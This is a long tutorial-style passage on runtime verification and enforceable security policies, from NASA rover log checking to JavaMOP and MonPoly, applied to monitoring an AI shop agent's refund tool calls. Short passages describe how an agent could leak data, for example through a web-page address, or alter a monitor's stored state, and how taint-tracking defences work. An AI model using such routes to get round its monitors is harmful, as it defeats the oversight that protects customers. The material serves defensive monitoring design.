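The monitor stores the time of the oldest refund that has no record after it and clears that time when a record arrives. If more than 60 seconds pass first, the rule is permanently broken. If the monitor runs only when an event arrives, and the shop's system crashes just after a refund, nothing will trigger the check when the minute is over. A regular timer event would solve this problem.

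### Testing the K9 rover's controller

The K9 controller executes plans, which are lists of activities with conditions on when they may start and stop. The NASA group generated both the plans and the rules automatically. To produce the plans, they wrote a small program describing every valid plan, then used Java PathFinder, a tool that explores all the runs of a Java program, to check the claim that no valid plan existed. Each counterexample to that claim was a valid plan they could use as a test.

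Another program then turned each plan into temporal rules for that plan alone. For example, a plan to drive to a rock and photograph it might produce the rule that the photograph must not start before the drive has ended. The group hoped this would be easier than writing rules that hold for every plan. Rules for a single plan can also be stricter, because general rules have to allow any order that some plan might call for. But a mistake in the program that generates the rules, such as a misreading of the plan language, could affect every test.

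Barringer and colleagues used Eagle to check the 35,000-line C++ controller. The first run revealed a previously unknown error, in which one task did not detect that another had ended too early. This shows that the method could find a real fault in a substantial program, but Barringer and colleagues give no count of plans, faults or false alarms, so we can't tell how often it would do so.

### Checking Curiosity's logs

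About ten engineers tested the flight software for NASA's Curiosity rover, launched in 2011, and a single test could produce hundreds of thousands of events. *From Scripts to Specifications* (Groce, Havelund and Smith, 2010) describes how the team began with scripts that sent a command and then waited for the expected replies, often for up to 60 seconds each. The scripts were slow and fragile. Because the spacecraft sent data in order of priority, replies could arrive out of order, and a script might miss one or use an outdated value.

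The researchers let each test finish and then checked the complete log with a new tool called LogScope. They didn't need to add instrumentation, because the flight software already produced detailed logs. In *Formal analysis of log files*, Barringer, Groce and colleagues argue that the same is true of many systems, whose designers have already allowed for the overhead of logging. AI agents often don't need extra instrumentation either, since the software that runs their tool calls can log each one.

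LogScope's rules have the form "if this event occurs, these must follow". Its designers left out operators such as "until" because they did not consider them "engineer-friendly". One rule applies to every command:

1. The spacecraft reports that it has dispatched the command.
2. It then reports success, with no report of failure in between.
3. Both reports arrive before the next flight-software command.

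This is a response rule, and its last condition makes the next command the deadline. If a report is missing when that command appears, LogScope records a violation. The rule also compares the command's name and number, so a success report for one command can't count for another. When a rule fails, LogScope prints only the events involved, so an engineer doesn't have to search the whole log.

In the first trial, the team sent commands in random groups of 400 and found a previously unknown fault that made the software report the same success twice. The rule above allows a second success report, so it would have missed this fault. The team found it with a more thorough version. An engineer then replaced unreliable checks of the rover's power module with hundreds of automatically generated rules, which exposed several more faults in the power and command software. Groce and colleagues, who helped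 build LogScope, do not say how many runs they checked in total or how many alarms were false.

The trials also showed that a log can list events in the wrong order. Commands carried the Earth time when they were sent and replies carried spacecraft time, so the software that assembled the log gave each command the time at which the spacecraft reported dispatching it. Even so, a command's effect occasionally appeared before the command. The flight software read many measurements in one pass and could stamp them all with the time the pass began, so a value might be newer than its timestamp. A rule requiring a command to come before its effect would fail on such a log even though the rover had behaved correctly.

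### Runs that did not happen

Havelund and Roşu acknowledge that their method examines single traces and so cannot prove a program correct. The faulty driver routine, for example, fails if a second user arrives while it is copying a packet. SLAM finds that path without running the driver, but a monitor reports it only if a second user happens to arrive at that moment during a test. In the K9 tests, the automatically generated plans determined which of the controller's runs took place, so they mattered as much as the monitor.

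Java PathExplorer can warn of a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, even if none occurred in the run it observed. Suppose one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. If the first thread finishes before the second begins, the run succeeds. But if each thread takes its first lock at the same moment, neither can continue. Artho, Drusinsky and colleagues describe an algorithm that can detect this risk from the successful run by recording the order in which threads take locks and looking for a cycle, here from A to B and back to A. The warning may be a false alarm, since the program might never let the two threads run at the same time.

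## No message after reading a file: which rules a monitor can enforce

The rover monitors reported violations so that engineers could fix the software, but a shop would want to stop an unchecked refund before it happens. That requires enforcement, in which the monitor sees each event just before it takes effect and can prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems are monitors of this kind.

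### Two states are enough

Schneider's first example is a rule for programs that arrive from elsewhere, such as downloaded Java code. The program may read files and send messages, but it must not send anything once it has read a file, because the message could contain what it read. He writes the rule as a security automaton, a state machine much like SLAM's lock rule, except that the monitor steps through it during the run:

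| State | On read | On send | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | go to File read | stay | stay |
| File read | stay | halt | stay |

On the run send, read, send, the first message goes out, the read changes the state, and the monitor halts the program before the second message. The refund rule also needs two states:

| State | On verify | On refund | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
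| Unverified | go to Verified | halt | stay |
| Verified | stay | stay | stay |

Reading a file takes a permission away, so a monitor that misses a read lets a forbidden message through. Missing a verify, which grants a permission, instead makes the monitor halt a harmless run. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule writer has to find them all. For example, an AI agent with no e-mail tool may still be able to send data out by requesting a web page whose address contains the data.

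The program must also be unable to change the monitor's state. Schneider and Erlingsson built prototypes that inserted the automaton into Intel machine code and Java programs, and kept its state in variables that only the inserted code could use. The shop's monitor therefore can't store its "verified" flag in a file that the agent can edit.

The fresh-check rule changes only one entry in the table, making a refund in the Verified state lead back to Unverified. Security automata can also have infinitely many states, so the state can be the set of customers who have passed a check or the number of unused checks.

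### Why halting works only for safety properties

Schneider first defines a policy broadly, as any condition on the whole set of runs a program can produce. He then narrows the definition by asking what information a halting monitor has.

1. The monitor sees one run. The policy must therefore judge each run by itself, and a program complies if all its runs do.
2. The monitor can't see the future. Suppose a partial run breaks the rule but some continuation would put things right. The program might stop before it gets that far, so the monitor has to prevent the partial run, and in doing so it prevents the continuation too. An enforceable rule must therefore forbid every continuation of a forbidden prefix.
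3. The monitor has to act after finitely many steps. If the rule forbids an infinite run, it must already forbid some finite prefix of that run.

Let P(σ) mean that run σ is acceptable, and let σᵢ be its first i steps. The last two conditions are then:

`if not P(τ), then not P(τσ)`, for every finite τ and every σ

`if not P(σ), then not P(σᵢ)`, for some i

Together they imply that every forbidden run has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

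A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce the rule that every refund is eventually recorded. When the program requests a refund, the monitor cannot determine whether a record will follow. If it halts the program then, it also prevents the valid run "refund, record". If it allows the refund and no record follows, halting the program only ensures that the refund is never recorded. In a similar example from Schneider, an automaton prevents a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it cannot make the seller serve that customer.

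The argument does not cover tools like SLAM, which work from the program's text. Schneider considered it an open question how much more a monitor could enforce with that information.

### Combining rules and tightening them

A halting monitor can only cut a run short, so several can work side by side. If one enforces the refund rule and another enforces "no send after read", the program continues as long as both monitors' tables allow its next action, and the resulting run obeys both rules. A shop can therefore write ten small rules and give each its own monitor.

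A monitor that enforces a stricter rule therefore also enforces the original one. A monitor that requires a verify immediately before each refund enforces the plain refund rule, but it also halts verify(u1), lookup(u1), refund(u1), where the agent only looked up the order between the check and the refund. Even a monitor that never lets the program start enforces every safety property that permits an empty run. A claim that a monitor enforces a rule is thus of little use without some account of the harmless runs the monitor stops.

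### Secrecy depends on runs that did not happen

"No send after read" is meant to protect secrets, but it is not the same as secrecy, which no halting monitor can enforce exactly. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a small example. A system holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Another system always outputs the secret bit. These are their possible runs:

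| Secret bit | Output | System that chooses freely | System that outputs the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | possible | possible |

In the first system, both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so someone who sees a 1 can't be certain of the secret. The second system always reveals it. Every run of the second system is also a run of the first, so no single run can show that a system leaks. A monitor that halted the runs in the two middle rows would make the first system leak, whereas removing runs can never break a safety property.

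Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces. Some rules about averages are also hyperproperties, such as a mean response time below one second across all runs. So is the requirement that an agent pay unchecked refunds in fewer than 1% of its runs, since one run isn't enough to tell whether the agent meets it. LTL can't express such rules because its formulas refer to one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extends LTL to HyperLTL, whose formulas can compare several traces.

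A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule about single runs. If a program sends nothing after its first read, none of its messages can contain what it read. But this rule also stops a program from reading a public price list and then answering a question about it. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) call this conservative enforcement, as opposed to precise enforcement, which does not change any acceptable run. Even the strict rule can leak information if outsiders can see that the monitor halted the program. A malicious program could read the secret bit and try to send a message only if the bit is 1, so the halt would reveal the bit.

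Designers of AI agents face the same trade-off. *SPA* (2026) describes a finer method, which labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is. The method then checks the labels on the arguments of each later tool call and blocks calls that break the tool's policy. An agent could then send the price list but not a customer's file.

This depends on knowing which data went into a message. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, and that a text can influence which tool an agent calls without leaving a trace in the call's arguments. A cautious monitor can treat everything the model writes after reading a secret as secret, but that is more or less "no send after read" again. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls marking too much data in this way over-tainting, and lists systems that reduce it by replacing the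 data with variables they can track. CaMeL, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) includes among such defences, separates the agent's sequence of actions from the data it handles, so outside text has less influence on what the agent does.

### Holding events back

Schneider's monitors can only let an event through or halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can also suppress or insert events. They require that such a monitor's output always obey the rule (soundness) and that a run that already obeys the rule come out unchanged (transparency).

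An edit automaton can enforce the record rule, which defeated the halting monitor, by holding events until the rule is satisfied:

| The program asks for | The monitor holds | The monitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| refund(u1) | refund(u1) | nothing |
| lookup(u1) | refund(u1), lookup(u1) | nothing |
| record(u1) | nothing | refund(u1), lookup(u1), record(u1) |

The refund goes out only if the record comes. Similarly, either all the steps of a database transaction take effect or none do.

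Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for every renewal property that permits the empty run and whose finite runs an algorithm can judge. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable, so the monitor keeps reaching points at which it can release what it holds. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the record rule. But suppose each refund needs its own record, and consider this endless run:

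refund 1, refund 2, record 1, refund 3, record 2, refund 4, record 3, …

Every refund gets its record, so the run is acceptable. But at least one refund is always waiting for its record, so the monitor would hold all the events forever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point with resources that a program opens and closes.

The extra power comes from the delay. In their earlier paper, Bauer and colleagues required the monitor to pass on each event of an acceptable run before reading the next. They proved that under this condition, edit automata enforce only safety properties unless something is known in advance about which runs the program can produce.

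To hold an event back, the monitor has to let the program continue as if the event had happened. Ligatti and colleagues note that this is impossible if the program sends an e-mail and then waits for the reply. A refund tool that returns a confirmation number from the bank poses the same problem. An AI agent might also tell the customer that the money is on its way while the monitor is still holding the payment.

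Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore assumes that an agent's tool calls take effect immediately and irreversibly. He proves that a gate that decides on each call before it runs, and must leave compliant runs unchanged, can enforce only safety properties. His counterexample, "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", has the same form as the record rule. Allowing the gate to replace one call with another does not enlarge the class of properties it can enforce.

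Editing can still improve how a monitor enforces a safety property. On the trace lookup(u1), refund(u1), verify(u1), a halting monitor allows only the lookup. An edit automaton could hold the refund until after the verify, producing lookup(u1), verify(u1), refund(u1). It could also insert the missing verify itself, if it is able to perform it. Bauer and colleagues mention a monitor that can't sign a document because it lacks the private key, and the shop's monitor may likewise lack a code that only the customer knows.

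Monitors that insert events are also harder to combine. A monitor that e-mails the manager after every refund may break the "no send after read" rule that another monitor enforces. Bauer and colleagues point out that two such monitors can safely run one after the other if they deal with separate sets of events.

### Events a monitor can only watch

A one-minute deadline turns the record rule into a safety property, but a halting monitor still can't enforce it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. The rule then holds, although the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

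Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact condition. They divide events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as clock ticks, and compare two rules:

- After a failure, there must be no login for at least 3 time units. The monitor can prevent neither the failure nor the ticks, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. The rule is enforceable.
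- Every request must lead to a delivery within 3 time units. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't refuse a tick. The rule is not enforceable.

Both rules are safety properties that mention time, but a login completes a violation of one, and a tick completes a violation of the other. Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety by requiring every forbidden run to have a prefix that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an event the monitor can only observe. They prove that a rule is enforceable if and only if it meets this condition, permits the empty run, and allows an algorithm to decide whether a finite run can still comply. Schneider's conditions were necessary for enforceability but not sufficient.

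For rules written in LTL or as finite state machines, a tool can check whether a monitor can enforce them before anyone deploys one. In a simple deterministic machine, the tool looks for a state in which the rule still holds but an observable event would break it. This check can require a lot of computation for large rules, particularly those with deadlines. For rules about nested events, such as undoing actions in reverse order after a failure, Basin and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide enforceability.

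### Which refund rules are enforceable for an AI agent

The software around an AI agent can hold back a tool call before it runs, but it can't prevent a customer's message from arriving or take back text the customer has already seen.

A monitor can still block text that the model has produced but the user has not yet seen. Many services display an answer in chunks while the model is writing it, so the monitor has to check each chunk before the user sees it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that does this for policies that forbid two patterns from appearing in the same answer. In Frost's example, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape". By the time the model writes "shape", the user has already seen "color", so the filter can withhold only the chunk that completes the pair. It does so even though the next letter might have been an "s", making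 the permitted word "shapes". Frost tested the filter on over 100,000 ways of cutting texts into chunks, and its decisions always matched those of a full rescan. Frost notes that this confirms only that the filter follows its policy, not that the policy catches harmful text.

The table applies the distinction to the shop's rules. It assumes that every payment passes through the monitor, that refunds take effect immediately, and that the customer can end a session at any time.

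| Rule | What completes a violation | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| A verify before any refund | a refund | yes |
| A fresh verify for each refund | a refund | yes |
| A verify of the same customer | a refund | yes, if the monitor stores who passed |
| A verify after open, until close | a refund | yes |
| A verify between open and close | the close | no |
| No refund after the customer cancels the request | a refund | yes |
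| No card number in the chat before a verify | the customer's message | no |
| Every refund eventually recorded | nothing in a finite run | no |
| Every refund recorded within a minute | a clock tick | no |

A monitor can't enforce the "between" version because the customer decides when the session closes. If the shop's own software decided when to close it, a monitor could enforce the rule in theory, but only by letting the refund through and then keeping the session open forever. The shop should use the stricter "after … until" version, which lets the monitor block the refund itself.

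The monitor can enforce the rule about cancelled requests even though it can't prevent the cancellation. It only has to detect the cancellation and refuse the refund that follows. The same applies to the result of an identity check, which comes from outside and is only recorded by the monitor.

A shop that needs its refunds recorded can reverse the order and require a record before each refund. The rule `always (refund → once record)` has the same form as the original refund rule, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking any refund that has no earlier record. The fresh-check version requires a separate record for each refund. The books may then list a refund that failed or that the agent never paid, but an accountant can find such an entry by comparing the books with the bank statement.

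A monitor can enforce any enforceable rule by refusing calls, without shutting the agent down, although Ray notes that a refusal may change what the agent tries next. Schneider had already observed that letting monitors notify a program instead of halting it doesn't change which rules are enforceable. Ray's proof also assumes that the gate can evaluate the conditions in its rule. For a refund, ordinary code can do this by reading the tool name, the customer ID and the stored result of the check. For a rule such as "never e-mail personal data to an unapproved address", something has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and the guarantee holds only as far as that judgement is correct.

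## Java library rules: tracking each object separately, and the false alarms

A monitor that enforces "verify the same customer before each refund" has to store which customers have passed the check. A monitor for a Java program may have to track far more, because one run can create millions of objects and a rule may apply to each one separately. Researchers have tested such rules on hundreds of real Java programs and counted how many reported violations were faults.

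The usual example concerns iterators. A Java iterator hands out the elements of a collection, such as a list, one at a time. Calling `next()` returns the next element, or raises an error if none is left. Calling `hasNext()` returns true if at least one element remains. The rule is that a program must call `hasNext()`, and get the answer true, before each `next()`. Roşu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, write it as a state machine:

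| State | On `hasNext()`, true | On `hasNext()`, false | On `next()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | go to More | go to None | error |
| More | stay | stay | go to Unknown |
| None | stay | stay | error |

As in the fresh-check rule for refunds, the action uses up the check. Roşu and Chen also give the rule in temporal logic, as `always (next → previously hasNextTrue)`, where `hasNextTrue` is a call to `hasNext` that returned true.

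### Two iterators and one monitor

Suppose a program uses two iterators, i1 and i2, and a single monitor of the kind built for NASA's rover software reads all the calls without distinguishing between the iterators. The table compares this monitor with two separate monitors, one for each iterator. After reporting an error, a monitor returns to Unknown.

| Event | Single monitor | Monitor for i1 | Monitor for i2 |
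|---|---|---|---|
| 1. hasNext(i1), true | More | More | |
| 2. hasNext(i2), true | More | | More |
| 3. next(i1) | Unknown | Unknown | |
| 4. next(i2) | **error** | | Unknown |
| 5. hasNext(i1), true | More | More | |
| 6. next(i2) | Unknown | | **error** |

The single monitor raises a false alarm at event 4 because the program did check i2, but the monitor treated that check as used up by i1. Lee, Chen and Rosu (2011) describe this mistake, in which two consecutive `next` calls on different iterators look like a violation. At event 6 the monitor misses a real violation because it accepts the check on i1 as permission to use i2. Trace 3 in the refund example, `verify(u1), refund(u2)`, passed for the same reason.

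### Splitting the trace

The two right-hand columns come from parametric trace slicing. The tool sorts the events into slices by the object they belong to and gives each slice its own monitor. The slice for i1 contains events 1, 3 and 5, and the slice for i2 contains events 2, 4 and 6. "Previously" now refers to the preceding event on the same iterator, so in i2's slice the event just before the last `next` is another `next`.

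The rule writer can ignore all this. Roşu and Chen have the writer state the rule as if only one object existed, and then put the symbol Λ and the object's name in front. The refund rule becomes:

`Λu. always (refund → once verify)`

In trace 3, the slice for u1 contains only a verify, and the slice for u2 contains only a refund. The second slice breaks the rule, so the trace now fails. The other three traces each involve only one customer, so their verdicts don't change.

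Some rules connect several objects. A Java program must not change a collection while it is still reading the collection through an iterator. Roşu and Chen use a trace with one collection, c1, and two iterators over it:

createIter(c1, i1), next(i1), createIter(c1, i2), update(c1), next(i1)

This rule needs a monitor for each pair of collection and iterator:

| Pair | Slice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
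| c1, i1 | createIter, next, update, next | violation |
| c1, i2 | createIter, update | no violation so far |

The update names only the collection, so it goes into both slices. An event that names no object goes into every slice. Suppose the shop's rule allows a refund only when a verify has occurred since the last `close`. Because `close` names no customer, one `close` cancels every customer's earlier verify.

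Tracking objects is harder when no single event involves all of them. A Java program can make a collection from a map, which is a table of keys and values, and then make iterators from the collection. Changing the map can invalidate an iterator, but no event involves both. The tool has to link the map to the collection through one event and the collection to the iterator through another.

Roşu, Chen and their colleagues built these ideas into JavaMOP, a tool that inserts monitors into Java programs. When a program breaks a rule, JavaMOP can run any code the user supplies, such as a log entry or a recovery step (Meredith, Jin and colleagues, 2011). Each monitor reads only its own slice and needs no information about other objects, so the rule can be written in any formalism that has a monitor generator (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2012). Early versions of JavaMOP required the first event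 in each slice to name all the objects, so they could not handle the map example. The 2012 method removed that restriction.

The Λ can appear only at the front of a rule, where it means "for every". A rule such as "some manager must have approved this refund" needs a quantifier inside the formula, so checking it requires a different kind of tool, such as MonPoly.

### Discarding monitors

A long run would soon fill the memory if the tool kept a monitor for every iterator the program created. Java deletes an object once no part of the program can reach it. After that, no `next` on that iterator can occur, so its monitor can never report anything new and the tool can delete it too. For the collection rule, the tool can delete the monitor for c1 and i1 once i1 is gone, even if the program keeps c1.

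A rule that requires something to happen later is violated once that thing can no longer happen. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage* (2017) uses an example routine that opens a file and writes to it, with the line that should close the file commented out. The program could still close the file while the file object is reachable. Once the object becomes unreachable, the program can no longer close it, so a monitor for "every opened file is eventually closed" can report the violation just before it disappears.

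Customers do not become unreachable in this sense, because u1 may come back next year. The shop has to decide when a check expires, for example by using a session scope.

### What monitoring costs

In *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, Guan and Legunsen (2024) ran the developers' own tests for 1,544 open-source Java projects with and without JavaMOP. The tool checked 160 rules for Java's standard library at the same time.

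| | Median project | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time with monitoring, as a multiple of the normal time | 7.9 | 23.6 | 5,002.9 |
| Extra time | 18.9 seconds | 249.1 seconds | 28.7 hours |
| Monitors created | 9,109 | 5.3 million | 1.4 billion |

A few extreme projects raise the averages. In 41% of the projects, monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds, a delay that earlier researchers had called acceptable during testing.

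Instrumentation, rather than running the monitors, took 60.5% of the total monitoring time, because JavaMOP inserts the extra code afresh each time Java loads the program. This delays a server that runs for months only once, at startup, but it delays a test suite on every run, and there may be many runs a day. Guan and Legunsen therefore tried to insert the code in advance. This worked for 1,279 of 1,532 projects and cut the overhead during testing by a factor of eight on average.

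Most of the checking was also redundant. JavaMOP produced 3.4 billion slices, but only 0.13% of them were distinct. The rest repeated the same events at the same lines of code, so they could not reveal a new fault. With an AI agent, repetition has some value, because the share of runs that skip a check estimates how often the agent will skip it. The monitoring overhead is also unlikely to matter, because an agent might make fifty tool calls in a run, and each takes far longer than a monitor's update.

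Runtime verification takes developers' time as well as machine time. In *Techniques for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification*, Legunsen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also count the time developers spend waiting for violations and inspecting them.

### How many violations were faults

For years, researchers used library rules mainly to measure how fast their monitors ran. In *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues tested whether the rules found faults. They ran JavaMOP on the tests of 200 open-source projects with two sets of rules. Other researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand from sentences in Java's documentation that contain words such as "must" and "should". The other 17 came from specification mining, in which a program derives rules from regular patterns in the traces of existing software.

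Legunsen and colleagues counted repeated violations of a rule at the same line of code as one. Two people usually examined each violation separately, taking between 4 and 54 minutes each. If they could not agree, one vote for "real" was enough to classify the violation as real. The team then sent the developers a proposed fix for each new fault. All this took an estimated 1,200 hours.

| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
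|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Rules that found a real fault | 11 | 3 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Real faults | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate, leaving out the hard cases | 82.81% | 97.89% |

The 114 real violations came from 97 different bugs, because some had the same cause. Developers had already fixed two of the bugs. Of the other 95, they had fixed 74 by the time of publication and rejected three.

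The researchers did not inspect the more than 4,700 violations of 21 other hand-written rules, because those rules were broken or unlikely to reveal a functional fault. Including them would almost certainly have raised the false-alarm rate. Two rules about closing output streams when closing has no effect produced 113 violations, which the researchers classed as false alarms because they did no harm. Leaving out both rules, on the view that these violations are poor style rather than false alarms, lowers the rate only to about 79%.

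The number of real faults may be slightly too high. The developers of joda-time, a date and time library, accepted 40 fixes, but 33 of them were to similar code in the project's tests. One developer wrote, "While I'm not convinced it is necessary, this will cause no harm." Accepting a harmless, ready-made change is weaker evidence of a fault than a crash.

The rates were similar for hand-written and generated tests, and for the projects' own code and the libraries they used, but varied far more between rules. A rule about locking a shared collection before reading it was right in 19 of 22 cases. The `hasNext` rule, the standard example in research papers, was wrong in 150 of 154.

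Three years later, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues) repeated the experiment on 18 larger, better-tested projects. The team dropped the 21 bad rules and inspected all 742 violations. The false-alarm rate was again about 85%, although the paper's own figures range from 84.12% to 86.80%. The `hasNext` rule was wrong in 183 of 196 cases. Much of the same team did both studies, so this is not an independent replication, but it shows that the high false-alarm rate was not limited to small or neglected projects.

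The second study also tested whether the documentation's wording could predict which rules were worth checking. The rules' creators had used that wording to label each one an error, a warning or a suggestion. In the first study, rules labelled "error" had more false alarms than rules labelled "warning" (91% against 77%). In the second, they had fewer (80% against 88%), so the strength of the wording is evidently a poor guide to which rules are worth checking.

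### Checking and knowing

Legunsen and colleagues give several examples of code that breaks the `hasNext` rule and is nevertheless correct. This is a shortened version:

```
1   list.add(1);
2   if (list.size() > 0)
3       b = list.iterator().next();
4   c = list.iterator().next();
```

Lines 3 and 4 each create a new iterator and immediately call `next()`. Each new iterator gets a new monitor that starts in the Unknown state, so the call to `next()` triggers an error report. But line 3 is safe because line 2 checked that the list is not empty. Line 4 is safe because line 1 added an element and nothing has removed it.

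The rule requires a call to `hasNext()`, but the program's safety depends on whether an element remains. Calling `hasNext()` is one way to make sure that one does, and the programmer here had two others.

A rule writer can extend the rule to accept other checks. For line 3, the new rule would link each iterator to its list and accept a positive `size()` as a check. It would also have to count calls to `next()`, since a size of one justifies only one call. Thummalapenta and Xie's tool, Alattin, automatically adds such less common patterns to mined rules, and Legunsen and colleagues recommend more work of this kind. Adding patterns can't help with line 4, where the program performs no check that could count as an event.

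The rule that a program must call `hasNext()` before `next()` is useful because it can expose a fault even when a test passes. If the test happens to use a non-empty list, an unchecked `next()` succeeds, and the missing check is the only sign that the program would fail on an empty one. Guan and Legunsen give this as the reason for monitoring tests that pass. However, the monitor can't distinguish a programmer who forgot the check from one who didn't need it, so it raises false alarms. Having the monitor call `hasNext()` itself just before every `next()` would remove them, but it would then catch almost nothing new, because Java already raises an error when `next()` finds no element.

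Programmers may also disagree about which code should do the check. In the second study, the developers of the image library imglib2 rejected 15 reported faults, all for fetching an element without checking first. One developer argued that a separate test should check the iteration and that all other tests could then assume it works. The researchers still consider these 15 to be faults, and they account for most of the 21 violations of iterator rules that the study counted as real.

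A program can also satisfy the `hasNext` rule with a check that is out of date. For example, it might call `hasNext()`, get true, and then empty the list before calling `next()`. Only the separate rule against changing a collection during iteration catches this fault.

### An agent that already knows the customer

Suppose a customer logs in to the shop's app before opening a chat, and the app passes the identifier u1 to the agent. The agent pays a refund without calling `verify`. The monitor reports a violation, but the shop may be perfectly happy with what happened. If it considers a login as good as a check, it can say so in the rule:

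`Λu. always (refund → once (verify ∨ login))`

This works because the shop's own software records the login. It is harder if the agent has inferred the customer's identity from the conversation, say because the customer knew an order number and a delivery address. The inference may well be right, but a thief with a stolen parcel would know the same details. Nobody can inspect a language model to see whether its conclusion was justified in the way that a reader can confirm line 4 of the Java example is safe from the three lines above it. A sensible policy is to accept another way of establishing identity only if it leaves an event that the agent cannot produce merely by asserting something.

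Other rules exist to ensure that a particular act is done, so nothing else can satisfy them. Suppose a law requires a bank to inspect an identity document before it opens an account. If a clerk skips the inspection after knowing the applicant for twenty years, the bank has broken the law even though the clerk is right about who the applicant is, so a monitor that reports this has not raised a false alarm.

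Permission is an even clearer case. If refunds above €500 need a manager's approval, an agent may correctly predict that the manager would agree, but the refund is still unauthorised until the manager approves it. An identity check finds out something that was already true, whereas permission doesn't exist until the manager gives it.

| Required step | What it provides | Can another route replace it? |
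|---|---|---|
| `hasNext()` before `next()` | knowledge that an element remains | yes |
| Identity check before a refund | knowledge of who the customer is | yes, if the shop accepts the route and logs it |
| Document inspection that a law prescribes | compliance, and a record of it | only if the law allows it |
| Manager's approval of a large refund | permission | no |

A shop may be unsure whether its rule requires the identity check itself or only that the identity be correct. To decide, it can inspect a sample of violations, as Legunsen and colleagues did, and consider whether anyone would object to each one if the identity turned out to be right.

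The answer matters more when the monitor blocks calls than when it only reports them. A false alarm in a test wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. If the monitor blocks the logged-in customer's refund, the agent can usually call `verify` and try again, so the customer answers one unnecessary question. Many shops would accept that for a simpler rule. But if the check sends a code to a phone the customer has lost, the strict rule blocks the refund even though the shop already knows who the customer is.

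## MonPoly: rules about names and deadlines, on company logs and on recorded AI agent runs

The shop may want a rule that every refund must follow an identity check made on the same customer within the previous day, since a check from last year is a poor reason to pay a refund today. MonPoly, a monitor from ETH Zurich, checks rules like this one, which combine a specific customer with a time limit. Its developers have run it on logs from Nokia and Google, and in 2026 another group used it on recordings of AI agents.

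### Names and time limits in one formula

MonPoly's rules use metric first-order temporal logic, which adds two things to the past-time rules of the rover monitors. "First-order" means that events have arguments and that a formula can say "for every u" (∀u) or "for some u" (∃u). "Metric" refers to time limits, such as the 60 seconds allowed for recording a refund. The method for monitoring this logic goes back to *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, by Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues. The shop's new rule is:

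`always ∀u. (refund(u) → once[0,24h] verify(u))`

The interval means "between 0 and 24 hours ago", so a check that is exactly 24 hours old still counts.

Unlike the rules for Java libraries, a MonPoly rule can also have "for every" and "for some" inside the formula. Suppose a large refund needs a manager's approval, and any manager will do:

`always ∀u. (largeRefund(u) → ∃m. once[0,24h] (approve(m,u) ∧ (¬demote(m) since promote(m))))`

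The last part is true if the shop has promoted m to manager and has not demoted m since. It is inside the "once", so m must have been a manager when giving the approval. If it were outside, m would have to be a manager when the shop pays.

MonPoly can also count and add up. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a rule that no one may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. In the example log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports her name and the $12,000 total. The logic works with sets, in which identical entries count once, so the formula has to include each withdrawal's position in the log. Otherwise, Alice's two equal withdrawals would add up to $6,000 and the monitor would miss the violation.

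### Tables instead of bits

For the plain refund rule, a single bit was enough to remember whether a check had occurred. With names and times, the monitor has to remember who passed a check and when, so MonPoly keeps a table. It first turns the rule into a description of a violation:

`refund(u) ∧ ¬once[0,24h] verify(u)`

At each event, it then looks for every value of u that makes this description true. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, work through a formula of exactly this shape. For the refund rule, the steps are:

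1. Delete all checks older than 24 hours from the table.
2. If the event is a verify, enter the customer and the current time, replacing any earlier entry for that customer.
3. List the customers who receive a refund in this event.
4. Cross out those who are in the table. Any name that remains is a violation.

Here is the calculation for trace 3, with times added, and for a second trace in which one customer receives three refunds:

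| Trace | Hour | Event | Checks in the table | Refund to | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 3 | 0 | verify(u1) | u1 at hour 0 | | |
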